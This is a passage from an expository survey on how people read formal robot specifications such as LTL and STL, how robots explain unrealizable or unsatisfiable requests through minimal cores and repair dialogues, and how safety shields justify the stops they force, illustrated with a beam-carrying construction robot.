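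The format of the specification made no significant difference to participants' scores. They saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree, a branching chart of conditions that other researchers also use to explain shields. They tended to prefer the text, which had no symbols to decode, but did not score significantly better with it, so unfamiliar notation can't have been the whole problem. A likelier explanation is that, in all three formats, readers still have to imagine every plan that fits the specification.

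More surprisingly, complexity had no significant effect either. The specifications contained between 17 and 49 symbols, nested two to four levels deep, so all of them were short by the standards of a working robot. Errors rose slightly with complexity, and Siu and colleagues think that stronger influences may have hidden the effect. These results don't show that a specification ten times as long is just as easy to read.

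### Drawing the robot's routes

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them explore might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 adults and a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications, written with words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of symbols.

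A control group answered only "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups used a form of active learning in which they had to draw routes before answering. They drew three routes that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

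Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, although people who drew routes spent about twice as long on the task. Only about fifteen people remained in each group after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up, so the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points.

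The 65% score in 2024 also can't be compared directly with the 2023 score, which was 20 points lower, because the two games were not identical and guessing between the two possible answers in 2024 would give 50%. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the 2023 result is about 18% and the 2024 result is 30%.

The routes people drew are more informative than their scores. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had understood the constraints well enough to draw legal winning routes, but took these as proof that every legal route wins. This fits Siu and colleagues' explanation of the affirmation bias. The bias itself is less certain, because in 2024 accuracy did not differ significantly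 between valid and invalid specifications.

One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant only had to work out whether the robot would reach the goal in time.

Winning has an exact definition in both games, so a model checker could have settled every case, and a defender of formal methods could object that nobody needs to do this by eye. Hurley and colleagues chose an exact definition because they needed one to mark the answers. On a building site, much of what the crew wants from the robot exists only in people's heads, so a computer can't check a specification against it. Hurley and colleagues expect people to do even worse with these vaguer aims, but that doesn't quite follow, since a rigger who knows the site may spot a dangerous route faster than a novice spots a losing move in an unfamiliar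 game. Neither experiment involved people judging the rules of a machine they worked with.

### A formula that experts get wrong

Some of the difficulty comes from the logic's operators, which people can misunderstand before they even try to imagine a plan. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* at Brown University after a roboticist introducing LTL at a colloquium made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students on a logic course each year from 2020 to 2022, as well as 29 researchers who had used LTL before.

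One of their questions asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state. The beam robot could have a similar rule, that its clamp opens exactly once on each trip. The obvious translation is "eventually the clamp opens, and from the next step on it is always shut":

$$F(\mathit{open} \land X\,G\,\neg\mathit{open})$$

Consider a run in which the clamp opens by mistake over a footpath at step 1 and again at the crane at step 3.

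| Step | Clamp | Open now and shut ever after? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | no |
| 2 | shut | no |
| 3 | open | yes |
| 4 onwards | shut | no |

The operator $F$ needs only one "yes" anywhere in the run, and step 3 provides it. The run satisfies the formula even though the clamp opened twice. The mistake is to read "eventually" as "the first time". A correct formula also rules out any earlier opening:

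$$\neg\mathit{open}\ U\ (\mathit{open} \land X\,G\,\neg\mathit{open})$$

Now the clamp must stay shut until a step where it opens and after which it is always shut. Only step 3 qualifies, but the clamp was already open at step 1, so the run correctly fails. Two formal methods researchers and fifteen students made this mistake in the surveys, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

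The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" ($G$). Without the $G$, the halting rule $G(\mathit{near} \Rightarrow X\,\mathit{still})$ applies only to the first step of the run. A robot that starts its shift in an empty yard would then satisfy the rule no matter what it did afterwards.

Participants made many more errors writing LTL formulas than reading them. When they translated English into LTL, students got 47% of answers wrong in both 2021 and 2022, and researchers got 28% wrong. When they translated LTL into English, students got 23% and 24% wrong in those years, and researchers got 15% wrong. The reading scores may overstate understanding, because a participant can turn "Red $U$ Green" into "red is on until green is on" without knowing what "until" requires. Greenman and colleagues therefore also asked whether particular runs satisfied a formula, and found that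 some students and researchers mistakenly believed that red has to go off when green comes on.

These participants did better than those in the MIT experiments, but they had training and an easier task. They judged a short formula or a single run, whereas the MIT participants had to consider every run at once. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single runs, they again found that people were worse at recognising runs that broke a formula.

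Older research on Z, a different specification language, supports the same conclusion. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, which Siu and colleagues summarise, students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, which formal semantics makes easy to know. They were right 79% of the time about logical implications and 63% of the time about incomplete operations.

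### Training and plainer wording

More training probably helps, but slowly. In experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. A single session of drawing routes made no clear difference. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that estimates which misconceptions a learner has and sets questions to match. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, most often by assuming an "always" that was not there. This error rate doesn't measure how much the tutor helps, because the tutor deliberately gives people more of what they find difficult.

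The right training may also have little to do with logic. Both MIT papers suggest that people who look for loopholes for a living, such as auditors and lawyers, might do better than experts in formal methods, but these experiments did not test that.

An exact translation of a formula into plain English can be as hard to read as the formula. The tutor's program turns $F(n \Rightarrow G\,z)$ into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which its designers admit is confusing. A smoother translation may be worse, because readers then interpret it as they would everyday conversation. Hurley and colleagues cite experiments in which specifications in ordinary language led people to do this instead of reasoning logically.

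### Language models that ask questions

Language models can translate between English and formal specifications in both directions, and ask about anything unclear. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first looks for missing times, numbers or conditions in a requirement and asks the user to supply them. A trained classifier then checks whether the requirement is ambiguous. If it is, the system generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares the results with the original sentence to work out what to ask the user. Once the requirement is clear, a language model writes the final formula.

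Their own illustration shows what can still go wrong. A user writes that if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal $x_2$ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The system then produces

$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \Rightarrow G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5)$$

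By the definition of $G$ in the same paper, the window from 0 to 30 seconds starts at the beginning of the run, not when $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. If $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula restricts the first 30 seconds of the run instead of the period from 100 to 130 seconds, which the user meant. It also requires $x_2$ to be *below* 0.5, but the user wanted it to fall *by* 0.5. Although the questions and answers were good, the formula is wrong, and only someone who reads STL carefully would notice.

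This is one example, and the system does well on average. On two standard collections of requirements, its formulas were more accurate than the best earlier system's by 13.9% and 12.6%. It detected vague or ambiguous requirements with 90.9% accuracy, and human evaluators judged more than 93% of its questions effective. These figures measure how well the system translates sentences into formulas, not whether the user could then predict what a robot obeying the formula would do.

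Another approach is to show the user the result. *VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a spoken-style command for a drone into STL. An optimiser computes a path that satisfies the formula, and the user watches the drone fly it in simulation before accepting or rejecting it. The user can also ask the model to explain the formula. In tests that included a treasure hunt with a key, a locked door and a chest, this planner completed its missions more often than one in which the language model chose the path directly. Van de Laar and colleagues did not measure users' understanding.

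If a drone will fly exactly the path on the screen, a simulation shows the user what it will do better than any formula could. The beam robot reacts to workers, so a simulated trip shows only one of many possible trips. A crew that watches one good trip and approves the rules makes the same mistake as the participants who stopped at one winning plan. Hurley and colleagues propose having a computer search for edge cases instead, meaning runs that only just satisfy the specification. The robustness score of STL makes such runs easy to find, but it is not yet known whether seeing them helps people.

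### Judging runs instead of formulas

The most promising results from studies with people come from a method that lets them avoid reading formulas. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents a tool called PICK. A language model or another source supplies several candidate formulas for the same English sentence. The tool computes short example runs that some candidates allow and others rule out, and the user accepts or rejects each run. A candidate is eliminated after two judgements against it and needs at least one in its favour to win.

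With the two clamp formulas as candidates, PICK could show the user the run in which the clamp opens at steps 1 and 3. Anyone on the site can see that this run is unacceptable, and rejecting it counts against the faulty formula. If the user's judgements rule out every candidate, the user learns that either the sentence was unclear, the candidates were all wrong, or the judgements conflict.

In the experiments, PICK made people significantly more accurate with text-matching patterns and access-control rules, and it helped novices do as well with LTL as participants who had training. The talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the novices in the LTL study had essentially no knowledge of the logic, and that the candidates were answers people had given in the earlier surveys. The median participant judged 8 runs with three candidates and 13 with nine.

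Other researchers are trying to reduce that effort. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, choose each run so that either answer eliminates about half of the candidates. With sixteen candidates, the user makes about four judgements, whereas comparing them in pairs could take up to fifteen. They also build runs for one fragment of a requirement at a time, so the user has fewer variables to follow. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends the idea to millions of possible formulas. The user labels runs and answers questions in plain language when able to.

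This method is better suited to choosing a specification than to understanding one. A user who has judged a dozen runs has good reason to think the winning formula is the best of the candidates, but may still be unable to predict what the robot will do in a situation that none of the runs included. The method also finds only mistakes on which the candidates differ. If every candidate measures distance straight ahead of the beam, none rules out the rear end swinging into a worker, and the tool may never show the user a run in which that happens.

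## How can a robot explain that it cannot do what it was asked?

A specification can match its author's intentions exactly and still be impossible to satisfy. Synthesis then produces no controller, which proves that none would work in the model. Researchers can extract from this proof a short reason in the operator's own words.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is the kind described earlier as a game between a robot and its surroundings. At each step, the surroundings move first by setting what the robot's sensors report, for example that a door is closed, and the robot responds with an action. Each side has initial conditions, rules it must always obey and goals it must reach again and again. Specifications of this form belong to a fragment of LTL called GR(1). Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough* that robotics researchers accept this restriction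 for the sake of speed. Synthesis time can grow exponentially with the length of a GR(1) specification, but doubly exponentially with the length of a full LTL formula.

A controller exists exactly when the robot has a winning strategy, meaning a way of choosing actions that satisfies its specification whatever the surroundings do within the assumptions. The specification is then called realizable. To check whether the robot can always obey its rules, a program marks every state in which the robot has no legal move, then repeatedly marks the states from which the surroundings can force it into a marked one, until there are none left to mark. A similar calculation deals with goals. If the robot has no winning strategy, the surroundings have one. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) lists three ways the surroundings can win while satisfying the assumptions: the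 robot violates its initial conditions, breaks a rule or misses a goal.

Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014), in *Unsynthesizable Cores*, separate two kinds of impossible request. A request is unsatisfiable if the robot would fail however its surroundings behaved, such as an order to start in the kitchen and avoid the kitchen. It is unrealizable if at least one permitted behaviour of the surroundings would make the robot fail. An order to follow a person and avoid the kitchen is unrealizable because the robot fails if the person walks into the kitchen. The operator has to change an unsatisfiable request, but may be able to make an unrealizable one achievable by adding an assumption about the surroundings.

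In both cases the failure can be a deadlock, in which the robot has no legal move, or a livelock, in which it can move forever but never reach its goal. One of their deadlocks would be easy to create on a building site. Suppose that whenever a worker is near, the beam robot must stand still and must also keep out of the loading bay. If a worker walks up while the robot is in the bay, these two cautious-sounding rules require it to stay and leave at the same time.

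### A door that others may close

Suppose the beam robot works inside a half-finished building, where it can get from the lobby to the store through the canteen or along a corridor. A door separates the lobby from the corridor. The operator gives five instructions:

1. Start in the lobby.
2. Go to the store.
3. Never enter the canteen.
4. Never go through the door while it is closed.
5. Always keep the warning lamp on.

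The specification includes no assumption about the door, so people may keep it closed forever. The robot could then wait indefinitely in the lobby with its lamp on, which makes this a livelock. The request is unrealizable but satisfiable, because the robot would succeed if somebody opened the door.

The lamp clearly has nothing to do with the problem, but Raman and Kress-Gazit's earlier software would have highlighted every safety rule along with the goal. They therefore look for a minimal core, a part of the robot's specification that cannot be satisfied under the assumptions but can be if any piece of it is removed. If the whole specification is $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s$, a minimal core is a part $\varphi_s^*$ of $\varphi_s$ such that no controller exists for $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s^*$, but one exists for $\varphi_e \Rightarrow \varphi_s'$ for every smaller part $\varphi_s'$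 of $\varphi_s^*$.

Their most dependable method keeps the starting point and the failed goal, leaves out one safety rule at a time and runs synthesis again.

| Rule left out | Rules still in force | Can the robot always reach the store? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (canteen) | 4, 5 | Yes, through the canteen | Keep rule 3 |
| 4 (door) | 3, 5 | Yes, through the closed door | Keep rule 4 |
| 5 (lamp) | 3, 4 | No | Discard rule 5 |

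The core consists of the starting point, the goal and rules 3 and 4. In the second row, the robot can drive through a closed door because nothing else in the model makes the door solid. The core is always minimal, meaning that removing any rule from it would make synthesis succeed. This is because the program keeps a rule only if synthesis succeeds without it, and discarding more rules later can only make the robot's task easier.

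This method runs synthesis once per rule, and the worst-case time for each run grows with the cube of the number of states. Each extra true-or-false fact in the model doubles the number of states, so it can multiply the time by eight.

Raman and Kress-Gazit also describe an often faster method that uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They make a separate copy of each fact for each time step, such as "in the lobby at step 0" and "in the lobby at step 1". They then add the rules and the map, and require the robot to be in the store at the last step. If no combination of values works, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which the software traces back to the operator's sentences.

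When a request is unrealizable, the solver could still satisfy every condition by setting the door to "open". To prevent this, the software first computes a counterstrategy, a way the surroundings can behave that stops the robot from fulfilling the request. Here the door stays closed, so the software fixes it as closed at every step before calling the solver.

The explanation depends on how many steps the solver considers. The store is two moves from the lobby, so with only one step the robot could not get there even if it had no rules to obey, and the solver would give the map as the reason. With two steps, it identifies the canteen and door rules as the reason. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest number of steps that is enough for a livelock, and they generally used 15 in their examples of unsatisfiable requests. Most calls to the solver took less than a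 millisecond, but in one example each call took about a minute. For livelocks where the surroundings' behaviour depends on what the robot does, they go back to leaving out one rule at a time.

### What "minimal" promises

Every rule in a minimal core is relevant to the conflict. The core need not be the smallest or the only one. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language with similar tools, therefore uses the more careful phrase "locally minimal".

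Suppose somebody adds a sixth rule to the example, "Never enter the store." If the program tests the rules in order, it discards rules 3, 4 and 5, because rule 6 alone makes the goal impossible, and the core lists only rule 6 as the cause. If the program tests rule 6 first, it discards that rule, and the core lists the canteen and the door instead. Both cores are minimal, but an operator who reads the shorter one and deletes rule 6 will find that the robot still refuses because of the canteen and the door.

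A core also does not show which of its rules is the mistake. Raman and Kress-Gazit treat the assumptions about the surroundings as fixed and search only the robot's side of the specification, so a missing assumption never appears in a core. In the example, the best solution may be to have someone open the door, but the core would lead the operator to consider sending the robot through the canteen or into a closed door.

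### The sentence the operator hears

Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, presented a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and explains in English why it cannot carry them out. The fuller account is Lignos, Raman and colleagues' *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*. As their software translates each instruction into logic, it records every step in what they call a generation tree. "Go to the lounge", for example, becomes a formula that creates a memory of having visited the lounge and another that makes having this memory a goal. When either formula turns up in a core, the software follows the tree back to the original sentence. Applied to the door example, a slightly shortened version of their wording would be:

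> The problematic goal comes from the statement "Go to the store." The statements that cause the problem are "Start in the lobby", "Never enter the canteen" and "Never go through the door while it is closed."

The core can include a rule that people would overlook. In one of their hospital examples, a robot must start in a hallway, always keep its camera on, never use the camera in a restricted area and avoid the lounge. The hallway is restricted, but the lounge is not. The explanation correctly includes the order to avoid the lounge because, in their model, the robot could otherwise move there as it switched the camera on. People could overlook this order because the conflict seems to involve only the camera and the starting point.

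For unrealizable requests, Lignos and colleagues also provide a game in which the user plays the robot and the computer controls the surroundings. If the orders are "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", the computer moves the person being followed into the kitchen. When the user tries to follow, the software blocks the move and shows the rule that forbids it. This makes the missing assumption much easier to see than a list of conflicting rules.

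In their user study, fourteen people directed a simulated robot through a search for bombs and hostages. The system understood 526 of the 559 commands analysed, or 94.1%, but this figure does not measure how well people understood the system's explanations. The researchers had excluded 69 other commands, including some the robot could not perform, such as going to places that were not on the map. Raman and Kress-Gazit's paper on cores has no user study. In its examples, the new method highlights far fewer sentences than the old one and omits irrelevant rules.

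### Questions that repair a specification

A counterstrategy describes how the robot could fail, so it also suggests which assumptions about its environment would prevent the failure. In *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) look for patterns that hold in every run of a counterstrategy and use their negations as candidate assumptions. In the door example, every run fits the pattern $F\,G\,\mathit{closed}$, meaning that the door stays closed from some point on. The negation is $G\,F\,\neg\mathit{closed}$, meaning that the door is open again and again. With this assumption, the robot can wait for the door to open, and synthesis succeeds.

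In *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017), Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues turned such assumptions into yes-or-no questions. Their two-armed Baxter robot sorted and stacked coloured blocks on a table. If synthesis failed, the software first added what the robot could currently see to the specification and tried again. If that failed too, it computed a counterstrategy, derived an assumption and asked, for example, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user said yes, it added the assumption and ran synthesis again. This continued until synthesis succeeded or the user had rejected every suggestion.

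The formula requires only that the robot see the blue block again and again, but the word "remain" in the question suggests that nobody will ever take the block away. A user who plans to borrow it for a minute might therefore answer no and reject an assumption that would have been true.

Boteanu and colleagues measured how well their model translated instructions into logic. They collected 60 instructions from online workers, trained the model on them, and tested it on the same 60. The model fully recovered the meaning of 42. They did not measure whether people understood the robot's questions or answered them correctly.

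In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) repaired gaps in a robot's map instead of assumptions about what others would do. They simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. Its map included the Kibo, Harmony and Columbus modules but not the connections between them. In one scenario, a person told it that Kibo was connected to Harmony and then ordered it from Kibo to Columbus. When synthesis failed, the software tried adding one possible connection at a time until synthesis succeeded. The first connection that worked was a direct link from Kibo to Columbus, so the robot asked whether this link existed. The person said no, so it asked whether Harmony was connected to Columbus. The person said yes, and the robot set off. The software took about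 5.5 seconds to find the first possible link and 1.4 seconds to phrase the question.

Their evaluation used three simulated scenarios, one of which needed no questions, and included no user study. It shows that the dialogue can work, but not that it helps people who are unsure of the answer. The method also adds only one fact at a time, so if the robot had known neither connection through Harmony, it could not have discovered that route by asking.

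Some repairs place heavy demands on the people nearby. DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control*, consider a robot that has to avoid a door when it is closed but is too heavy to stop instantly. Assuming that the door opens again and again is not enough, because it might close just as the robot arrives. They suggest the extra assumption "The door must not close if within 1 meter of it." This is in effect an instruction to whoever uses the door, and the operator's agreement does not bind other people who use it later. DeCastro and colleagues also warn that automatic revisions can miss what the user wanted, and they recommend explaining each one to the user. A repair may also include more assumptions than it needs. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) points out that programs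 which add assumptions one by one do not usually go back to check whether the earlier ones are still necessary.

Even when synthesis succeeds, the robot may not finish its task. Conner and colleagues tested software for four kinds of task, including making coffee and flying a quadcopter. When the assumption that repeated attempts eventually succeed was written in one particular way, synthesis could produce a controller that entered a cycle from which it could never reach the goal. Because synthesis had succeeded, there was no core to explain the problem. Their software now checks each finished strategy for such cycles before it builds a controller.

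Other obstacles never reach the synthesis program. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline a request, includes an order to pick up the warm cup when the camera image cannot show which cup is warm. The robot has to recognise that it lacks this information; there are no conflicting rules to find.

### Why success is harder to explain

A core can be short because it only has to identify a few rules that no controller can satisfy together. When synthesis succeeds, it picks just one of the many controllers that the rules allow. *Explainable Reactive Synthesis* (2020) notes that synthesis may arbitrarily settle anything the specification leaves open. For example, a robot may wait two steps before going through an open door only because of the order in which the program searched.

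Lignos and colleagues' robot can answer "What are you doing?" because synthesis labels each state of the controller with the goal the robot is pursuing. In their example, the robot must reach the kitchen without entering the dining room, so it takes a longer route through the study. When the operator asks, it correctly replies that it is trying to visit the kitchen, but this does not explain the detour.

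An engineer could explain the detour by adding "go through the dining room" to the specification and running synthesis again. Synthesis then fails, and the core contains the rule against the dining room. The game about following a person into the kitchen explains single moves in much the same way. This only works when the alternative is impossible. If the robot could have taken the other route, synthesis succeeds and there is no core, so the answer is that either route would have worked.

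The size of a controller is another obstacle. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) describes a safe controller that another program had produced as a 300,000-line, 418-megabyte table. The dtControl software reduced it to a decision tree with three nodes, partly by choosing among the safe actions in each state to keep the rule simple. The tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model. Discarding some safe actions can make a robot less efficient, but it does not make the robot less safe.

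*Explainable Reactive Synthesis* proposes recording reasons while building the controller. Its program starts with a few of the required properties and adds the others one at a time. Whenever it must change the controller, it shows a counterexample in which the previous version breaks the new property. An engineer can see why each change was necessary, but choices that no property forced remain unexplained.

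*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) comes closer to an equivalent of the core for systems that work. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees an outcome whatever else happens. If the robot stopped in the lobby, for instance, the closed door and the ban on the canteen might be a sufficient reason, and the state of the lamp would be irrelevant. The paper gives formal definitions and algorithms for finding such reasons and for answering contrastive questions, but its prototype is not yet fully automatic.

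## How can a robot explain why its safety system stopped it?

A robot with a working controller may still halt halfway through a job because a safety component has overridden it. Such a stop is easier to explain than an arbitrary choice among permitted routes, because the component intervenes only when a definite condition is met, and the robot can report that condition. For example, an action's risk may have exceeded a limit, or a worker may be standing inside a set distance. In recent work, Rieder and colleagues summarise a shield, a type of safety component, in small decision trees. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use a log of the rules that were active to answer workers' questions in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*.

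*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that every "why" question has an implicit "rather than" in it. A foreman who asks a robot "Why did you stop?" may mean "rather than drive on" or "rather than go round", and the answers can differ. It also helps to know what would have changed the outcome. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) pairs each reason with a value that would have done so. In its example, the robot ended a task because the user's frustration level was 0.8. At 0.7 or below, it would have repeated the sequence.

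### Putting a number on each action

Rieder and colleagues start with an MDP and a safety rule. A model checker computes the risk of every state $s$, which is the probability of breaking the rule within the next $h$ steps if the robot takes the safest available action each time. The risk of a particular action $a$ is a weighted average over the states it might lead to:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\;\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

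Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$. In the earlier example, the beam robot is four metres from a worker. If it drives on, the distance at the next step is three, four or two metres, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the risks of those states are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, the risk of driving on is 0.014 + 0.002 + 0.030 = 0.046. Suppose the only other action is braking, with a risk of 0.01.

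An engineer also chooses a limit, $\epsilon$, on the risk of an action. The limit sorts the states into four classes and determines what the shield allows in each.

| Class of state | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the limit | Every action |
| Critical | Some within the limit, some over it | Only the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | All over the limit, but the rule is not yet broken | Only the least risky action |
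| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | Nothing |

With a limit of 0.05, the beam robot's state is safe. With 0.03, it is critical and the shield blocks the robot from driving on. With 0.005, it is dangerous and the robot may only brake. The worker is four metres away in all three cases, so "safe" here means acceptable to whoever set the limit. Designers can also give the robot a fixed fallback for dangerous states, such as halting.

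*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates these steps for small simulated worlds. In one, a robot has to cross slippery ground near lava, and the chosen limit determines how far from the lava the shield keeps it. That distance follows from the calculation, so nobody writes it down. The finished shield is a large table that lists the allowed actions in each state but not the reasons for them.

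### Three answers about one car

Rieder and colleagues add the reasons in three layers. In their example, a car at position 3 is four metres from an object at position 7. The shield has blocked the car from keeping its speed, and an operator asks why.

The first way to explain a stop is with a decision tree that covers every state. Each branching point tests a condition on the state, and each end point, or leaf, assigns the state to one of the four classes. For example, the car's state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.

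If the operator wants to know which actions are allowed, the software builds another tree for just the states in that leaf. In this tree, braking is the only safe action because the distance is less than 5 metres. Above 5 metres, the car could also keep its speed. This answers the contrastive question and gives the distance that would have changed the outcome. The state remains critical up to 10 metres, so some other action, presumably accelerating, must still be too risky between 5 and 10 metres.

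The last layer shows what would go wrong if the car kept its speed. At the next step it would be at position 5, two metres from the object. Even if it then braked, it would reach the object within two more steps.

To produce this answer, the software assumes that the car takes the blocked action once and then the safest available action at every later step. It lists the sequences of states that end in a violation, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds the limit. Sequences that begin the same way share a branch, so together they form a tree, called an execution tree. Assuming the safest later actions makes the explanation persuasive, because an operator can't object that the car would have braked later.

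When outcomes depend on chance, the probability given in an explanation may understate the risk. Frozen Lake is a standard test in which a simulated robot crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. With a risk limit of 0.075, the shield forbids moving north from one square. The execution tree for that move contains sequences with a total probability of 0.08. The software stops adding sequences once their total passes the limit, so 0.08 is enough to prove that the move is too risky, but the actual risk may be higher.

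The limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole journey. The risk calculation assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible from then on, but the learned controller may accept a risk just under the limit at every step. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a limit of $\epsilon$, the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a limit of 0.075 and ten steps, this is 54%. A robot that seldom goes near a hole will do far better than this worst case. But the bound holds only if every state the robot reaches has at least one action within the limit, and the Frozen Lake map includes dangerous states, which have none. An operator who hears that an action was "within the 7.5% limit" could easily mistake that for the risk of the whole trip.

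### How small the trees are

dtControl shrinks its decision tree by discarding some safe actions. A shield can't do this because it must let the learned controller choose any safe action. Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into layers. They tested this on a simulated motorway where a car must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with a risk limit of zero.

| Motorway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the tree of state classes | Average nodes in a tree of allowed actions |
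|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the last row, just under 70 nodes and an average of 36. With either set of figures, most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the hardest case, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and the layers together are about five times smaller than the single tree. At fixed speed, the layers give no further reduction. The averages also include some large trees. For two lanes and variable speed, one of the trees of allowed actions has 81 nodes, while the others are small.

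Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and did not test the trees on users. Node count is a questionable substitute for such tests, because somebody who asks about one stop reads only one path through a tree, and path length grows much more slowly than the number of nodes. A tree of yes-or-no questions with 555 nodes has 278 leaves, so its longest path has at least nine questions. For trees of 57 and 45 nodes, the minimum is five each, or ten for someone who reads both. The real trees may be lopsided, but the layers could well save an operator less reading than the node counts suggest. A clearer benefit of the layers is that an operator who only wants to know how serious the situation is can stop after the first tree.

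Older research doesn't settle how much the size of an explanation matters. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the evidence limited and conflicting. One study it reviews found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how interpretable they were, but in another, medical experts rejected a program's rules for being too short. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, some participants thought even a two-layer tree was unnecessary on the first screen, and one wanted to see only their own position on the branch. Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with decision trees than with formulas.

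The size of the tree also depends on the questions used in it. Rieder and colleagues wrote some of these by hand, such as the distance to the nearest hole or whether there is a car alongside. On the three-lane motorway, much of the tree deals with special cases in which the car can escape by changing lanes. They report that a question written for these cases would make the tree drastically smaller, but that writing it would require knowing the domain well. Crowded surroundings also make the trees larger. With holes covering about 4% of the ice, the trees stayed small even on large maps, but at 20% they grew, because a robot between several holes may have no good move.

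Computing the trees of allowed actions took one to four seconds on average on a laptop. That is fast enough to give a foreman an explanation after the robot has stopped, but too slow to help a worker who is about to be hit.

### A log that answers questions

Xu and colleagues built their method around a robot that carries steel beams across a building site, so their case is close to the beam robot. At each time step $t$, it stores a safety state:

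$$S_t = \langle H_t, R_t, E_t, P \rangle$$

$H_t$ describes the people nearby, including their positions and directions of movement. $R_t$ describes the robot, including its speed and load. $E_t$ describes the robot's surroundings, including anything that blocks its view. $P$ is a list of safety limits, such as the minimum distance from a worker, and has no time index because it does not change.

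The task controller proposes an action, and the safety controller compares the state with the limits. Every rule that applies goes into the set of active constraints, $C_t$. If this set is empty, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, an order of priority determines which safer action replaces it. The robot then stores a decision trace:

$$D_t = \{S_t, u_t, C_t\}$$

where $u_t$ is the action it took. In one of the paper's examples, a forklift blocks the robot's view while a worker moves behind stacked materials. The robot's confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required 0.60, and it slows down.

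If a worker asks why the robot stopped, the software looks up the constraint in the trace and reports that visibility was too low. If the worker asks why the robot didn't carry on, the software checks the rejected action against the limits and reports which limit it would have broken. For a "what if" question, the software copies the stored state, changes the fact the worker asked about and evaluates all the rules again. For example, if the forklift left and confidence rose to 0.65, the visibility rule would no longer apply, and the robot could continue unless another rule prevented it.

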